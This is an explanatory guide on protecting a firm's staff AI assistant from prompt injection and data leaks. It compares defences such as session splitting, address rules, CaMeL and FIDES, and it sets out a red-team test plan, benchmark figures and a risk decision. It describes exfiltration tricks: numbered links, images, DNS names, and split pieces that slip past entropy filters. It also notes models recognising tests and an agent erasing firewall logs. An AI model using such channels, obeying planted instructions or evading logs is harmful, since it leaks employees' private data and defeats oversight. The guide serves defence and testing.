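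Willison points to a 2025 paper that describes six design patterns for agents that read untrusted text. In plan-then-execute, the agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text, so a hostile email can't add a call. In map-reduce, a separate copy of the model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as a date or a yes. A hostile document can corrupt the answer about itself but can't influence how the agent reads the others.

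Splitting makes some work tedious. An employee who wants hotels near each of 12 suppliers would have to move 12 addresses between sessions, unless the firm builds the program that passes them. Splitting also does little to prevent targeted phishing or inference of group membership. In the private session, a fraudster's email can still make the assistant give false bank details, and a manager can still ask which of her staff might be ill. Meta says its rule isn't enough to protect against misinformation in an agent's response, excessive privileges or the agent's own mistakes.

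### Restrict web addresses

If the firm keeps web access in a session with private data, it has to control every outgoing request. An exact-address rule lets the agent open only addresses it received from an approved source. The program around the model enforces the rule by comparing text, so the rule still applies if an email persuades the model to break it.

Limiting the assistant to approved addresses protects less if an attacker can get addresses approved. In September 2025, Anthropic's web fetch tool for developers accepted any address in the user's messages or in results from the developer's own tools. Willison objected that developers often paste untrusted text into user messages. If the staff assistant accepted addresses found in emails, a fraudster could send one email containing 100 links, numbered 00 to 99. The assistant could then reveal two digits of a price by opening the matching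 link. The firm should let the assistant open only addresses that the employee types or that the search tool returns.

Even then, an attacker may own some of the search results, and the assistant's choice among them can reveal a short fact, just as its choice among links can. The rule also has a drawback, because the assistant can't follow links. It can open a hotel's front page, but not the page with the room prices unless a search returns that too.

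### Why domain allow-lists fail

A domain allow-list controls which sites the agent or the employee's browser may contact, but not who can read the data afterwards. In the Superhuman and Claude Cowork cases, an approved site stored the data where an attacker could read it, and in SearchLeak an approved site forwarded it.

Willison considers an allow-list safe if none of its domains can be used to extract data, but says such domains are tricky to find. Before approving a domain, the firm should check whether an outsider can read anything stored there, whether the site fetches other addresses on request, and whether its registration could lapse. Large general-purpose sites will usually fail the first two checks. A hotel chain's site may pass, although the chain will still see the requests.

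The firm can close this outlet completely for sites it uses often by keeping copies of them. A program downloads the pages every night, and the assistant reads the copies from the firm's own server. Because the program requests the same pages whatever the assistant is doing, the requests reveal nothing about the context. The copies can be up to a day old, so the assistant can't use them to check whether a room is still free.

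### Block images and previews

The chat window should remove outside images before any part of an answer reaches the browser. It should also show web addresses in full as plain text, so that the employee can't open one with a careless click. The firm can turn off link previews in its team chat, or at least for text from the assistant.

These changes cause little inconvenience in most offices. The assistant's answers no longer include hotel photographs and maps, and employees have to copy addresses by hand. Previews are more popular, so turning them off for everyone may cause complaints.

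A separate web session is probably better than no web access. Blocking all network access would be simpler, but people might not put up with it. Adam and colleagues expect users to quickly disable a sandbox without network access so they can get their work done. At the firm, an employee who can't search the web through the assistant might instead paste her manager's emails into a personal chatbot, which would be a worse leak and leave the firm with no log of it.

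### Labels that travel with data

Address rules treat every request to a site alike, whether it contains a hotel's name or a price ceiling. Information-flow control bases the decision on the data. Each piece of data carries a label, which the software checks before the data goes anywhere. Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in 1976.

A simple label has two parts. The first is the set of people and servers that may read the data, written *R*. The second records whether the data came from a trusted origin. When a program combines two pieces of data, *x* and *y*, the result takes the stricter value of each part:

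*R*(*x* and *y* together) = *R*(*x*) ∩ *R*(*y*),

and the result is trusted only if both *x* and *y* are. Software may send data to a recipient only if that recipient is in *R*.

Suppose anyone may read the supplier's address, but only the employee and her manager may read the price ceiling. The software allows a web search containing only the address. If the search also contains the price ceiling, the search company is no longer in *R*, and the software blocks the search, whether a hostile email or the model's own mistake put the price ceiling there.

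Labels also catch leaks that no rule about a single tool would. Adam and colleagues saw Claude 4.5 Haiku copy a configuration file into a new project and later publish the project, which exposed a private key in the file. Copying and publishing were both legitimate. A label on the key would have followed it into the new project and stopped the publication.

Language models make labelling difficult because anything in the context can influence anything the model writes. Once the assistant has read the manager's emails, a cautious system must give all the assistant's later output the same label as those emails. The system would then block every web search, even one for the weather. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, avoid this by keeping most data out of the main model's context.

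### CaMeL

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two models and an interpreter, which is an ordinary program that carries out instructions. CaMeL would handle the hotel request as follows:

1. The first model, called privileged, sees the employee's request but no emails or web pages. It writes a short program: find Tuesday's appointment, search the mail for that supplier, extract the address, search the web for hotels near it.
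2. The interpreter runs the program line by line and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from ordinary text, the interpreter gives the text to a second model, called quarantined. This model has no tools and can only fill in the requested field, in this case an address.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and permitted readers, and passes these labels on to anything calculated from it.
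5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the firm's policies. It then makes the call, refuses it or asks the employee.

A hostile email can't add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before anything read the email. It can still trick the quarantined model into putting the price ceiling in the address field. The label then protects the price, because it marks it as coming from a private email that the search company isn't allowed to read.

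But the same label blocks the real address, because it came from the same email. The firm must either ask the employee to approve each search or write a policy that lets addresses out. If the policy lets addresses out without checking them, the disguised price can leave too. A firm that uses CaMeL must therefore still decide which data may go where.

CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with injection attacks, with what the paper calls provable security. An undefended system completed 84%. An earlier version of the paper reported 67% for CaMeL. The proof covers only actions that the policies forbid, so an attack can still succeed if a policy is wrong. CaMeL also uses nearly three times as much text per task, which makes it slower and more expensive.

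Some leaks remain possible. If a program opens a harmless page only when a private value is "yes", the site's owner learns the value from the visit. CaMeL has a stricter mode that also labels decisions of this kind, but it blocks more legitimate work. An employee who asks for a summary of a hostile email can also still get a false one.

### FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft described FIDES in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Instead of writing a whole program in advance, its main model chooses one step at a time, as an ordinary agent does:

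1. Every message and tool result gets a label for trust and a label for permitted readers.
2. When a tool returns untrusted or private text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
3. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it.
4. If the model needs a fact from the text, it can ask a quarantined model a question with a restricted answer, such as yes or no.
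5. If that isn't enough, the model can read the whole text, but its context then takes on the text's labels.
6. Before each tool call, FIDES checks two policies. Consequential actions require a trusted context, and data may go only to its permitted readers.

The fourth step is the main advance over simple labelling. A yes or no from a hostile email may be wrong, but it can't contain an instruction. On AgentDojo, this selective hiding let the agent complete more tasks securely than a version that put every result into the context. The gain depends on the task, because an agent that has to read a long untrusted email to decide what to do next will still lose permissions.

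FIDES can adapt when a search fails or a tool returns something unexpected, which is difficult for CaMeL because its program is written in advance. CaMeL's guarantee is simpler, since outside text never reaches the model that plans.

Both systems need accurate information about what each tool does. In an example from Adam and colleagues (2026), a tool that saves a file also reports the file's size to a metrics service, which its description doesn't mention. Their software analyses a tool's code and lists its effects, such as network requests and changes to files, and the program around the model checks this list before each call. Small sandboxes inside the tool can enforce a narrower limit, such as writing only to one folder. So far, they have tried a prototype on one real tool server. A firm also can't easily analyse a tool whose code another company keeps secret.

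Willison calls CaMeL promising but points out that neither it nor the design patterns help people who combine ready-made tools themselves. A 400-person firm would probably have to wait for its supplier to offer such a system.

### Training models to resist

Most suppliers instead train the model to ignore planted instructions, and add filters that look for hostile text. The case for training is that users keep all their tools and that it has worked quite well. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained through self-play to find weaknesses before a model's wider release. It also reports that OpenAI's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so those tests could no longer measure progress.

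Published figures on "prompt injection" can refer to either of two kinds of attack. In a direct attack, the person typing to the model tries to override its instructions. In an indirect attack, the instruction is in something the model reads, which is the danger for the staff assistant. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October results for that model, which resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones.

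Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, the document describing the model's safety tests, uses a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a success rate of 0.2% for attackers with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded in the card's 129 browser scenarios, but with a sample of that size, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%.

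The security company PromptArmor tested newer models with attacks based on its own research. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* inserts them into long professional tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. The table compares its results with the Gray Swan figures in Anthropic's card:

| Model | Gray Swan's benchmark, within 15 attempts | PromptArmor's test (k = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4% ± 2.2 |
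| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4.3% ± 2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 7.6% ± 3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 10.0% ± 4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 33.3% ± 6.7 |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded five times as often in PromptArmor's test, even with fewer tries (a smaller *k*). PromptArmor sells AI security and advertises its high success rates against leading models, so it had a reason to choose effective attacks, as real attackers do. Some of PromptArmor's attacks aim at harms the staff assistant couldn't carry out, such as ransomware.

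Even the ranking of models varies between sources. ctsd's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article from a German IT firm, gives failure rates on indirect attacks of 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 4.8% for Opus 5. PromptArmor ranks the two in the opposite order, though its margins of error overlap.

A single system card can also lead to opposite summaries. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had achieved the best result yet on Gray Swan's benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* cites researchers who concluded from the same card that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection. Both can be true because the card covers several tests. On coding and computer use, for example, Mythos 5 scored between two earlier models. A firm should therefore look for the test that most resembles its own agent's work and disregard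 the overall summaries.

### Is a 1% failure rate too high?

Willison objects to filters that catch 95% of attacks, and his objection also applies to better filters, since "99% is a failing grade" in application security. If each try has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tries 69 times has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At Opus 5's rate of 0.2%, an attacker who sent one hostile email to each of the firm's 400 employees would have a 55% chance of at least one success, if every assistant read its email.

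Real attempts aren't independent, because some attacks work repeatedly and others never do. This helps the defender somewhat. At 0.2% per attempt, at least one of 15 independent attempts would succeed 3.0% of the time, but the measured figure was 2.0%. Skill also matters. In a November 2026 contest described in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts broke a model's safeguards, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants had any success. The contest covered attempts to get forbidden answers as well as prompt injections, and many participants may have tried only a few times.

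Repeated attempts still raise an attacker's chance of success. VentureBeat reports figures from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model. When the model operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, the attack success rate was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it was 57.1% after 200 attempts. The same card reports a 0% success rate after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so the agent's environment made more difference than the safeguards did.

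Defenders of filters reply that a layer doesn't have to be perfect to be worth having. They can express the benefit as an expected loss:

expected loss = attempts × chance the model obeys × chance the filter misses × harm per success.

With 400 emails and a 0.2% chance that the model obeys each one, the firm should expect 0.8 successful attacks. A filter that catches 80% of the attacks reduces this to 0.16. On this view, Willison's standard would also rule out spam filters and staff training, which are useful even though they sometimes fail.

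This calculation wrongly treats the filter's 80% as fixed. An attacker who knows about the filter can keep rewriting the email until it gets past both the filter and the model. Researchers who adapted their attacks this way have defeated many published filters that did well against a fixed list of attacks.

The two sides seem to be right about different attackers. A filter will reduce losses to a fraudster who sends the same text to thousands of firms and moves on. It offers much less protection from someone who wants this firm's prices and can test emails on a copy of the same assistant. Harm per success, the last factor in the formula, doesn't depend on the attacker's persistence. If the mail tool never returns bank account numbers, repeated attempts can't obtain them. The firm should therefore use a resistant model and a filter, but it shouldn't grant access that would be acceptable only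 if these defenses never failed.

### Restrictions compared

A reasonable design for the staff assistant has one session for private data and another for the web. The private session uses the employee's own permissions, returns calendar times without titles, and displays no outside images or live links. The HR tool answers from a few fixed tables with added noise. The web session also follows an exact-address rule, in case an employee pastes something private into it.

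The table compares how each restriction affects each harm. The fourth column covers requests from authorised users, such as a manager who asks the assistant which of her staff might be pregnant. Closing network outlets doesn't stop her from getting the answer, because it appears on her own screen.

| Restriction | Data leaking to outsiders | Targeted phishing | Authorised user infers group membership | Work it prevents |
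|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove sources and fields | Leaves less to leak | Leaves fewer details to exploit | Removes some clues, but patterns remain | Tasks that need the removed data |
| Use the asker's permissions | Limits a leak to what one person can open | Limits the details in the same way | Protects records she can't open | Jobs that have no asker |
| Return computed answers | Releases a few bits per call | Keeps names and account numbers back | Hides records, but repeated counts need limits | Questions nobody foresaw |
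| Split private data from the web | Stops planted text from sending private data directly | Protects the details, but allows false answers | **Nothing** | Quick tasks that use both |
| Exact-address rule | Stops long messages, but short facts can leak | Protects most details, but allows false answers | **Nothing** | Following links |
| Domain allow-list | Works unless an approved site stores or forwards data | Same as for leaks, but allows false answers | **Nothing** | Using unlisted sites |
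| Block images and previews | Closes those outlets only | Removes some deceptive links, but allows false answers | **Nothing** | Seeing photographs, maps and previews |
| Information-flow control | Stops transfers that break a policy | Protects the details, but allows false answers | Nothing, if she may read the data | Some complex tasks, and others need approval |
| Training and filters | Makes success rarer | Makes success rarer, including for false answers | Little, because her request contains no attack | Harmless tasks that set off a false alarm |

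## Test the restricted agent and decide

The firm's design for the staff assistant uses one session for private data and another for the web. The firm should attack the assistant before staff use it, because a forgotten permission or display setting can undo a restriction that looks sound in the design.

### Plant canaries and harmless instructions

A canary is a unique fake record that the firm plants in a source, so that its appearance anywhere else proves a leak. The firm sets up a test employee with her own mailbox, calendar and folders, and puts a different canary in each sensitive field. For example, an email from her manager could give the price ceiling for an invented supplier called Hallowmere Castings. If that name turns up in a web address, the firm knows that data has leaked and which email it came from. A canary can also be a fake password for an account that the firm has set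 up to send an alert when anyone tries to log in.

A canary has to be unusual enough not to appear by chance, but ordinary enough to pass for real data. A price of £14.20 could easily appear by chance, and a file named "CANARY" is obviously fake. Realism matters because models sometimes recognise tests. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic found that in 43% of its automated behavioural audits, Claude Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. Those audits weren't office tasks, and cheema complains that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the model's behaviour changes as a result. Still, a test that resembles an ordinary week's work is safer to rely on.

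The firm then plants harmless test instructions in every source that outsiders can write to, which its inventory already lists: emails and attachments, calendar invitations, supplier documents that colleagues save, and web pages. The instructions should have the same aims as a real attacker's, but with the firm's own test server as the destination:

- open an address on the test server that contains a canary;
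- end the answer with an image from the test server;
- tell the employee that a supplier has a new bank account, and give an invented number.

The firm should count the results for each aim separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, tried five attacks on an agent and got an average success rate of 57%. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out that this average hid large differences between the attacks. Stealing the user's largest files had a low success rate but would have done far more harm than sending a harmless email.

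The wording of the instructions matters too. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute raised the success rate of attacks on one model from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks specifically for it. They developed the attacks on some user tasks and measured them on others. The model dates from October 2024, but a tester at the firm can use the same method by rewriting the instructions that fail, then testing the final versions on requests not used in the rewriting.

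Public collections of attacks may be too easy to resist to make a good test. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, released 95 attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models they tested. An assistant running on a closed model could resist all 95 and still be vulnerable. Attacks that work on strong models make a better test. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that such attacks were particularly likely to work on weaker models too, while the reverse wasn't true.

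### Ask as different people

Some leaks happen without an attacker, so the firm should also ask ordinary questions from accounts with different rights. A receptionist, a purchasing employee and a line manager can each ask the assistant for salaries, passwords and the names of colleagues who are often ill. The receptionist's answers should never contain the canary from the finance director's folder. The tester should also remove one account from a project and use that account to ask about the project again the next day, in case the search index still uses the old permissions.

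For the HR tool, the firm can add invented people to a test copy of the personnel records. A tester with a manager's account then tries to find out which of them has declared a disability, by asking directly and by requesting a series of counts. The firm also needs to run the over-disclosure test described earlier on drafts for outsiders.

Every task also needs a control run without planted instructions. If a canary reaches the test server in a control run, the assistant's normal behaviour caused the leak, and a better defence against prompt injection won't fix it.

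### Record traffic as well as answers

The firm should record every tool call and result, every request the browser makes while displaying an answer, and every request that arrives at the test server. Reading the answers isn't enough, because 95% of the successful attacks in *Silent Egress* left the final answer looking harmless. The firm should keep recording for about an hour after each test, since a saved file or a link preview can send data later.

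It should also cover domain-name lookups. Before a program connects to a site, it looks up the site's address through a name server. If the site's name begins with "ceiling-14-20" and ends with an attacker's domain, the lookup can carry the price to the attacker's name server, even if a firewall then blocks the connection.

Testers should count blocked attempts separately from leaks. When Lan and colleagues tested a list of allowed domains, their model tried to send out the secret in all 30 runs, and the list stopped it every time. Someone who counted only leaks would have given a perfect score to a model that always obeyed the attacker, and the firm would not know that its safety depended entirely on the list.

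### Keep the log outside the agent

The program around the model should write the log, and the model should have no access to the log. If the model wrote it, the log would contain only what the model reported, and a hostile email that can make the model leak data can also make it omit the leak.

An agent that can write to the log could also destroy evidence. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other security agencies, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it does both. The agencies recommend isolating agents so that they cannot write to logs.

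The staff assistant can't delete anything, but it could read the log if the firm kept it in an all-staff folder. Anyone could then ask the assistant what a colleague had been asking about, because the log holds every employee's questions and the text of the emails retrieved to answer them. The firm should keep the log on a separate system, name the few people who may read it, and set a date for deleting old entries.

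A firewall record is a useful check on the program's log, but encryption usually hides from the firewall everything in a web address after the site's name, so the program has to record the full address before it sends the request. If the firewall record shows a request that is missing from the program's log, something else sent it, such as the employee's browser.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the firm tries 300 attacks and no canary gets out. If each attack has the same independent chance *p* of causing a leak, the chance of seeing no leaks in *n* attacks is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper limit on *p*, with 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean result would occur only 5% of the time:

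(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 / *n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 attacks without a leak, the firm can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1%.

An attacker can try many times, however. At 1% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The table makes the same calculation for tests of other sizes:

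| Attacks without a leak | Upper limit on the rate per attempt | Chance of a leak in 100 attempts at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 99.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Small tests therefore prove very little. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a study of combined defences, uses a slightly more cautious formula and gives an upper limit of 8.8% on the attack success rate for 40 runs with no successful attacks.

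A clean result is also quite likely when the danger is real. If 0.2% of attacks succeed on average, a test of 300 attacks has a 55% chance of recording no successes.

The limit applies only to attacks like those the firm tried, and 300 attempts can't cover every attack. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues studied, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

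The 300 attacks should also differ from one another. If the tester uses 10 wordings 30 times each, and every wording either always works or never does, the 300 attacks provide only as much information as 10, and the upper limit is 26% of wordings.

If an attack succeeds, the firm should fix the weakness and start counting again from zero. The fix changes the system, so the firm can't report the other 299 attacks as a test with no failures.

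### When repeated attempts are not independent

The 63% is based on the assumption that attempts are independent, and the measured figure for Claude Opus 5 was somewhat lower. CAISI found a similar gap when it made 25 attempts at each of its five attacks, which raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the result would have been almost 100%.

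Attackers can bring their success rate closer to the formula's prediction by varying their wording. Based on tests of a very small open model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimates that ten varied attempts would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one prompt sent ten times. The firm should therefore treat the formula as a reasonable estimate for a persistent attacker and an overestimate for a fraudster who sends everyone the same email.

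### Weigh each harm separately

Suppose the tests of the restricted assistant give these results:

- No canary left the private session in 300 attacks. In 12 of them, the assistant put an outside image in its answer, and the chat window removed it.
- The assistant repeated false bank details from a hostile email in 9 of 300 attempts.
- Of 60 briefings for a supplier, 15 included something the supplier shouldn't have.
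- The assistant worked out who had written an invented comment in the staff survey.

Many firms would score each problem's likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers. This gives a weekly leak of a hotel booking (5 × 1) the same score as the rare exposure of an employee's medical history (1 × 5). The scores only rank likelihood and severity, but multiplying them treats them as measured amounts.

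A better method is to write down a plausible range for each factor and see whether the decision changes within it. For the false bank details, 9 out of 300 is 3%, but the true rate could be from about 1.6% to 5.6%. The firm might guess that it will get between 10 and 1,000 such emails a year. The assistant would then give false bank details between 0.16 and 56 times a year, or from once every six years to about once a week.

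That range is far too wide for a forecast, but the firm's decision is the same anywhere within it. One false account number could cost the firm a large payment, so even at the low end the firm should confirm every change of bank details by telephone, using a number it already has. If the decision changed within the range, the firm would need either more data or a restriction that works at both ends.

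Severity should reflect what the attacker could reach if the attack worked. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests assuming that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. For the staff assistant, this means imagining a stranger who can search one employee's mailbox. The firm might survive the exposure of a typical employee's mailbox, but the HR team's mail contains sick notes from all 400 staff.

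The firm should record the number of people affected alongside severity, because one leaked HR mailbox could harm hundreds of people while one leaked price ceiling harms only the firm. It also shouldn't add leaks, phishing and inference into a single total, because different parties bear the harms. A leaked price costs the firm money, but an employee may lose a promotion if a manager infers that they are ill. In a single total, a benefit to the firm could cancel out a harm to someone who had no say.

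| Harm | How likely after the restrictions | Who is affected | How bad it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaking to outsiders | Briefings that contain too much are likely. A leak through a closed outlet is unlikely, but the test can't rule it out | Usually one employee or one supplier | Mostly a weaker bargaining position, occasionally an employee's health |
| Targeted phishing | False answers could be rare or weekly | Anyone who can approve a payment, and the firm | A large payment to a fraudster |
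| Inference of group membership | Likely if someone asks and the clues are in records they can open | Individual employees, often without their knowledge | Lost work or unfair treatment that is hard to prove or reverse |

### What official guidance asks for

Most of the official guidance concerns agents that can act. OWASP (2025), an open-source community that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications last December with input from over 100 experts. OWASP says the list covers agents that "plan, act, and make decisions". The risks listed include hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and exploiting people's trust in agents.

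| Guidance | What it asks for | How it treats agents that can only read |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic list | Checking an agent against ten kinds of risk | No separate entry |
| CAISI's advice on testing | Attacks written for the model, repeated attempts and separate results for each attack | Its five example attacks all need a tool that sends messages or runs programs |
| The six agencies' joint guidance | Minimum privileges, named owners for risks, low-risk tasks and protected logs | No separate advice |
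| David C's NCSC article | Limits that don't depend on the model, monitoring, and owners who know that some risk remains | No separate advice |
| GDPR impact assessment | A written assessment of the risks to people before processing begins | Not mentioned, but reading counts as processing |

A read-only agent could get a perfect score on CAISI's five attacks simply because it can't send email or run a script, and still leak data through an image. Another OWASP list, on language-model applications, has a similar gap. It describes a hostile message that tricks a mail assistant into forwarding private emails, and suggests read-only access as one fix. That would stop the forwarding but leave web requests and images open as ways to leak data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the exposed agents as those that can both read private data and take action for the user. A firm could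 easily conclude that this excludes its read-only assistant, although a web fetch is enough of an action to leak data.

NIST may fill some of these gaps. ExecutiveGov reports that the agency plans to publish guidance under its AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covers industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity.

The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the UK's NCSC and the US National Security Agency, covers some problems of agents reading more than they need, such as a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who is asking. But the agencies also say that organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Finding a hotel is such a task, but the mailbox that the assistant searches for the supplier's address is sensitive. On a strict reading,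 the firm shouldn't connect mail at all. If it does, it should record the decision as a departure from the guidance and give its reasons.

David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. This rule is also difficult to follow. Once the staff assistant had read a supplier's email, it would have only the supplier's rights, so it couldn't open the next message in the employee's inbox. A summary of unread mail would end at the first outside email. The firm's design breaks this rule and depends instead on the private session having no way to send data out. David C adds that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk of prompt injection, it may not be a good use for a language model.

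The GDPR focuses on the risk to people rather than to the organisation. Article 35 requires a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put individuals at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The regulation's definition of processing includes "retrieval" and "consultation", so making an agent read-only doesn't remove this duty.

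Under EU regulators' guidelines, a project with two of nine warning signs will usually need an assessment. The staff assistant has at least three: it handles sensitive data, uses new technology, and affects employees, who have less power than their employer. Where appropriate, the firm must also ask staff or their representatives for their views. If the assessment shows a high risk that the firm can't reduce, it must consult the regulator before starting the project.

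A firm that follows only one of the two kinds of guidance will probably miss something important, because they cover different harms. An impact assessment might leave out the price ceiling because it isn't personal data, and the joint security guidance contains no advice on preventing a manager from inferring an employee's religion.

### The decision on the staff assistant

The firm makes four changes after the test. It removes the survey comments from the assistant's sources and requires a telephone call to confirm new bank details. It excludes the HR team's mailboxes, because an attack on one of them could expose everybody. Staff must also draft messages to outsiders in a session with no tools, pasting in only the facts the recipient needs. This is slower, but the assistant can't add details that staff didn't give it, such as a clinic appointment.

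| Source or feature | Decision |
|---|---|
| The employee's own mail | Allowed in the private session, except for the HR team |
| Calendar | Times only, with no titles, places, guests or notes |
| Department files | Allowed, under the employee's own permissions |
| All-staff folders | Only those that someone has checked for salaries, passwords and personal details |
| HR statistics | A few fixed tables, with added noise and a limit on the total number of answers |
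| Supplier bank details | A tool that replies "match" or "no match" |
| Web search and web fetch | Separate session with no private sources and an exact-address rule |
| Outside images and live links | Removed from answers |

The hotel request now takes perhaps a minute longer, because the employee in purchasing has to type the supplier's name and copy the address between sessions. In return, the search company no longer learns about Friday prayers unless she mentions them herself.

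Somebody has to accept the risks that remain, and the joint guidance recommends that organisations define who owns them. The choice matters because an IT manager who has promised to deliver the assistant, for example, isn't well placed to judge the harm to an employee whose illness it reveals.

| Remaining risk | Main safeguard | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile email makes the assistant give false information | Telephone confirmation of payment changes | Finance director |
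| An employee sends out more than the recipient needs | Drafting session with no tools | Head of the employee's department |
| A colleague infers a protected trait from records they may open | A ban on such requests, and a log that could expose them | Managing director, after consulting staff representatives |
| Data leaves through an outlet that nobody has found | Canaries and network records | Managing director |

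The directors can accept a financial loss on the firm's behalf, but they can't consent for an employee whose religion the assistant reveals. When they sign the third row, they are only taking responsibility for preventing that harm and dealing with it if it happens.

The joint guidance also recommends expanding access in stages. The firm could begin with 20 volunteers for 40 working days. At five requests a day each, they would make 4,000 requests, enough to show what ordinary use looks like before all 400 staff join.

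This decision wouldn't suit every firm of the same size. In a medical practice, where ordinary mail contains patients' records, the reason for excluding the HR team would apply to almost everyone. The practice should give the assistant no access to mail and accept that it will be much less useful.

### Signs of a leak in the logs

After launch, the firm should keep the canaries in place and check for them automatically, because they cause very few false alarms. Other warning signs are less reliable. If a monitoring rule wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, 400 staff making five requests a day will trigger 20 false alarms a day, or about 400 in a month of 20 working days. If one real attack occurs that month, whoever checks the alarms will probably have stopped looking carefully by then.

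Some patterns still deserve attention:

- **Many similar fetches.** A series of requests to one site whose addresses differ by only a letter or a number may be spelling something out.
- **Overlapping counts.** Requests for HR tables that differ in only one category or date may be a differencing attack, even if they come from different accounts.
- **Searches that don't fit the request.** An employee who asks for a summary of unread mail gives the assistant no reason to search for "price ceiling" or "password".
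- **Failed calls.** David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a series of failed tool calls may reveal one before it works.

Filters for random-looking text can help, but they miss data that an attacker has split up. One filter that Lan and colleagues tested blocks a value in a web address if it has more than 10 characters and an entropy above 4 bits per character. Entropy measures how varied the characters are, and a value with *n* characters can't have more than log₂(*n*) bits per character, so a value needs at least 17 characters to set off the filter. The researchers' split attacks used four-character pieces, which are too short for the filter to catch, so the firm has to examine all of a session's requests together.

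### What reopens the decision

The firm approved a particular combination of model, tools, sources and display settings. The decision should name the changes that require a new review:

| Event | What may have changed | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The firm or supplier adds a tool | There may be a new source or outlet | Update both lists and test every source with the new tool |
| The supplier changes the model | The assistant may obey more attacks or add more private details | Repeat the attacks and the over-disclosure test |
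| Someone shares a new folder or connects a form | The assistant can read more, or outsiders can write to it | Search the folder and plant test instructions |
| The supplier adds a feature that displays links or images, saves files or remembers conversations | Data may leave through the display, or hostile text may persist | Record the network traffic on every device that displays answers |
| A canary appears in the wrong place, or a researcher publishes a relevant attack | A restriction may not work | Disconnect the affected source until the firm finds the cause |
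| Six months pass without a review | Attackers may have better methods | Test again with new attacks |

Attack success rates can differ widely between models from the same family. According to the figures on Schneier on Security, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% of the time against GPT-5.6 Luna. A supplier might describe a switch from one to the other as a minor update.

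The model can even change between requests. According to Anthropic's system card, when a safety filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead. The log should therefore record which model produced each answer, and the firm's contract should require the supplier to announce changes in advance.

The firm can also run a few attacks automatically every night to catch unannounced changes. At 20 attacks a night, the firm would need 15 nights after a change of model to reach 300 again. Until then, it can claim only the weaker limit that its new tests support. If no attack succeeds on the first night, that limit is about 14%.
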